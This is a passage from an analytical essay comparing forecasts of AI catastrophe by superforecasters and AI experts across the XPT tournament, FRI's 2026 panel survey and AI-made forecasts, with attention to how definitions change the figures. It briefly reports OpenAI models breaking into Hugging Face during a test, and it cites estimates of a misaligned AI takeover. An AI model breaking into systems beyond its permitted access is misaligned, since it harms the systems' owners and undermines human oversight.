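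Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change, and predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

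FRI explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Their success is therefore limited evidence about extinction risk. The no-change rule puts the chance of extinction at zero for every date, and it would look accurate until extinction happened.

FRI also sorted participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The most accurate quarter was not consistently more or less worried than the rest, consistent with the near-zero correlations. FRI concludes that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run estimates to believe.

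The experts did better on the AI questions, but this gives limited support to their extinction forecasts. Those questions measured how fast AI would improve, and the postmortem survey suggests that speed accounts for little of the disagreement about extinction. The superforecasters' medians in that survey were a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070, and about 0.11% if it does not. If news since 2022 led a forecaster with these medians to raise the chance of AGI to 90%, their overall extinction forecast would rise from 0.225% to about 0.9%. A forecaster with the AI experts' medians who made the same change would go from 2% to 5.5%. The second forecast would still be six times the first, and the gap in percentage points would have more than doubled.

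The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the experts will again have been clearly more accurate about the speed of progress. If he hasn't, the result will barely favour either group, because both thought that outcome much more likely.

### Asking again in 2023 and 2026

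FRI went back to a few of the participants in May 2023, so a change in their answers could not have come from a change in who was answering. The only public account of the result seems to be one sentence by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, who writes that they mostly kept to their forecasts. He does not say how many people FRI asked, how it chose them or what numbers they gave. He may have been thinking of FRI's adversarial collaboration that spring. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the sceptics' median in that project moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%.

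Alexander also estimated what the superforecasters would say if they had responded to the news as forecasters on the site Metaculus had. The Metaculus estimate of AI catastrophe had risen from 6% to 15% in a year. Raising the superforecasters' 2.13% by the same factor gives about 5%. He doubted that they would move that far, and the later evidence supports his doubt.

That evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). According to FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026 asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The event and the deadlines of 2030, 2050 and 2100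 are almost the same as in the XPT. The survey did not ask about extinction, so its results can't be compared with the XPT's extinction estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

The XPT and the panel differed more in their participants and conditions. The XPT had at most 32 AI experts, who had volunteered for a long tournament about existential risk. The panel is much larger and broader, and its early surveys included 68 economists and 119 people who worked on AI policy. Its members fill in surveys and explain their answers in writing, whereas XPT participants argued in teams for months. FRI measures the panel's accuracy as questions resolve, but it describes nothing like reciprocal scoring for answers about 2100 in its account of the 2026 survey.

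FRI's post gives medians only under assumed rates of AI progress. The medians without those assumptions come second-hand, from a Bloomberg article that the Greek news site Insider.gr relayed in September 2026.

| AI catastrophe by | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2026 | AI experts, 2022 | AI experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.35% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 0.88% | 5% | 2% |
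| 2100 | 2.13% | 2.4% | 12% | 5% |

For 2100, the experts' median was 5.6 times the superforecasters' in 2022 but only about twice as high in 2026. The two expert medians come from different groups of people, which probably explains the narrower gap. It would be surprising if AI experts had become less worried over that period.

When FRI told the panel to assume rapid progress, with AI able by 2030 to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median expert still put the risk by 2100 at 10%. The XPT's AI experts had put it at 12% without being told to assume such progress. This fits the suspicion that the XPT attracted unusually worried experts, but doesn't prove it. Some experts may have become less worried as governments paid more attention to AI, and only a survey of the same people could separate this change from a difference in who took part.

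The superforecasters' medians for 2050 and 2100 hardly changed, even though AI had improved faster over the four years than superforecasters had expected. Their median for 2030 rose tenfold while the time remaining fell from about eight years to four and a half, so the implied risk per year rose nearly eighteenfold. The old and new medians for 2030 are both so small that the increase may partly reflect how people choose between tiny numbers.

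According to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimistic and pessimistic panellists both argued that AI is more dangerous if it arrives earlier, because there is less time to prepare. This casts doubt on Alexander's 2023 view that people with very low estimates were unlikely to be considering that argument. The median expert's forecast for 2100 was 2% if progress is slow, with AI remaining a capable assistant, and 10% if it is rapid. For 2030, the forecasts were 0.08% and 1%. The panellists disagreed more about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to meet the threshold, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

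FRI closed the survey before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The 2026 medians therefore don't reflect that news, just as the 2022 medians don't reflect the release of ChatGPT.

### Forecasts made by AI systems

Philip Tetlock is also involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems make the forecasts. Tim Harford reported in the *Financial Times* in September 2026 that these systems put the chance of AI killing about a tenth of humanity at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. XPT forecasters considered a similar event, and two of their three deadlines were the same. Prizes and reputations do not affect AI systems as they might affect people.

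These upper limits are too loose to favour either side. In the table above, all four human medians for 2030 are below 0.5%. For 2050, three are below 5% and the fourth is exactly 5%. The AI systems' estimate of 8.5% for catastrophe from any cause by 2050 is more informative, because it is nearly as high as the 9.05% that the XPT's superforecasters gave for the whole period to 2100.

Agreement between AI systems and people would be weak evidence that their estimates are correct, because language models are trained on human writing that probably includes the XPT's results and many other published estimates of AI risk. A model that outputs 2% may be repeating a figure from its training data.

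The Outlook's more promising feature is that it includes smaller disasters, starting at the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Researchers can observe losses of that size and score the forecasts. Harford suggests that these forecasts might help us understand larger risks. That is possible, but the XPT's short-range questions were also supposed to help with the long-range ones, and so far they have not.

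### How much the definition changes the figure

FRI's 2026 survey shows the effect of the threshold especially clearly because the same panel estimated the chances of both a smaller AI disaster and a catastrophe by the end of 2050. The smaller disaster was defined as AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance, about 80 times the 0.88% for a catastrophe. The median expert gave it 62%, about 31 times the 2% for a catastrophe. The superforecasters thought the smaller disaster was slightly more likely than the experts did, so general complacency about AI does not explain their lower estimate for a catastrophe.

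Estimates can depend as much on the kind of event being forecast as on its size. In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came before such AI existed. That is about twelve times the XPT superforecasters' figure for AI catastrophe, but a takeover need not kill anyone. If one takeover in twelve would kill a tenth of humanity, a 25% chance of takeover implies about a 2.1% chance of catastrophe by that route, which is close to the superforecasters' figure. Their figure also covers disasters without a takeover, such as a nuclear war set off by faulty military software. The two groups may still have disagreed a good deal, but we can't tell how much from these two numbers.

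Some of the most alarming recent figures use a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the XPT's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts from late 2025. The experts judged that, if business continued as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of the XPT's threshold.

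Even so, the threshold cannot be the whole explanation. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 85%. But FRI's panel gave at most a 25% chance by 2031 to an event with the same financial threshold and a far lower death threshold. The 18 risks surely overlap, which would bring the 85% down. The experts in the two studies also differed, and people may give higher estimates when they consider dangers one at a time.

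The popular term "p(doom)" is also ambiguous about whether the probability assumes that advanced AI arrives. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, write that it typically means the probability of human extinction within the 21st century, but they distinguish this from the probability of extinction once transformative AI has arrived. In the XPT's postmortem survey, a similar condition, that AGI arrived by 2070, raised the superforecasters' median from 0.225% to 1%.

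### How people quote the 2022 medians

The XPT's figures have spread well beyond forecasting circles and have sometimes been misattributed. *The Economist* attributed them correctly, giving the superforecasters' medians and the AI experts' separately. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse* quotes the passage.

A September 2026 article in the Irish Times attributes the superforecasters' medians to both groups. It describes a study of 89 superforecasters "and other experts", then gives 2.1% and 0.38% as what "they" estimated, and omits the experts' own medians. A reader would think that the experts had agreed to the lower figures, but they still disagreed with them after four months.

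The article contrasts these figures with a 2023 forecast by nine people, who gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. The XPT figures are for a much smaller event, the death of a tenth of humanity, by 2100. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whose book on prediction the article discusses, thinks the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth, but also that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". The gap between the XPT's two groups would have been better evidence for her second point, because both groups answered the same question.

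Even Karger, who helped run the tournament, mistakenly gave the any-cause medians of 6% and 1% as the medians for AI in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris. These figures are twice the AI experts' forecast for AI and 2.6 times the superforecasters'.
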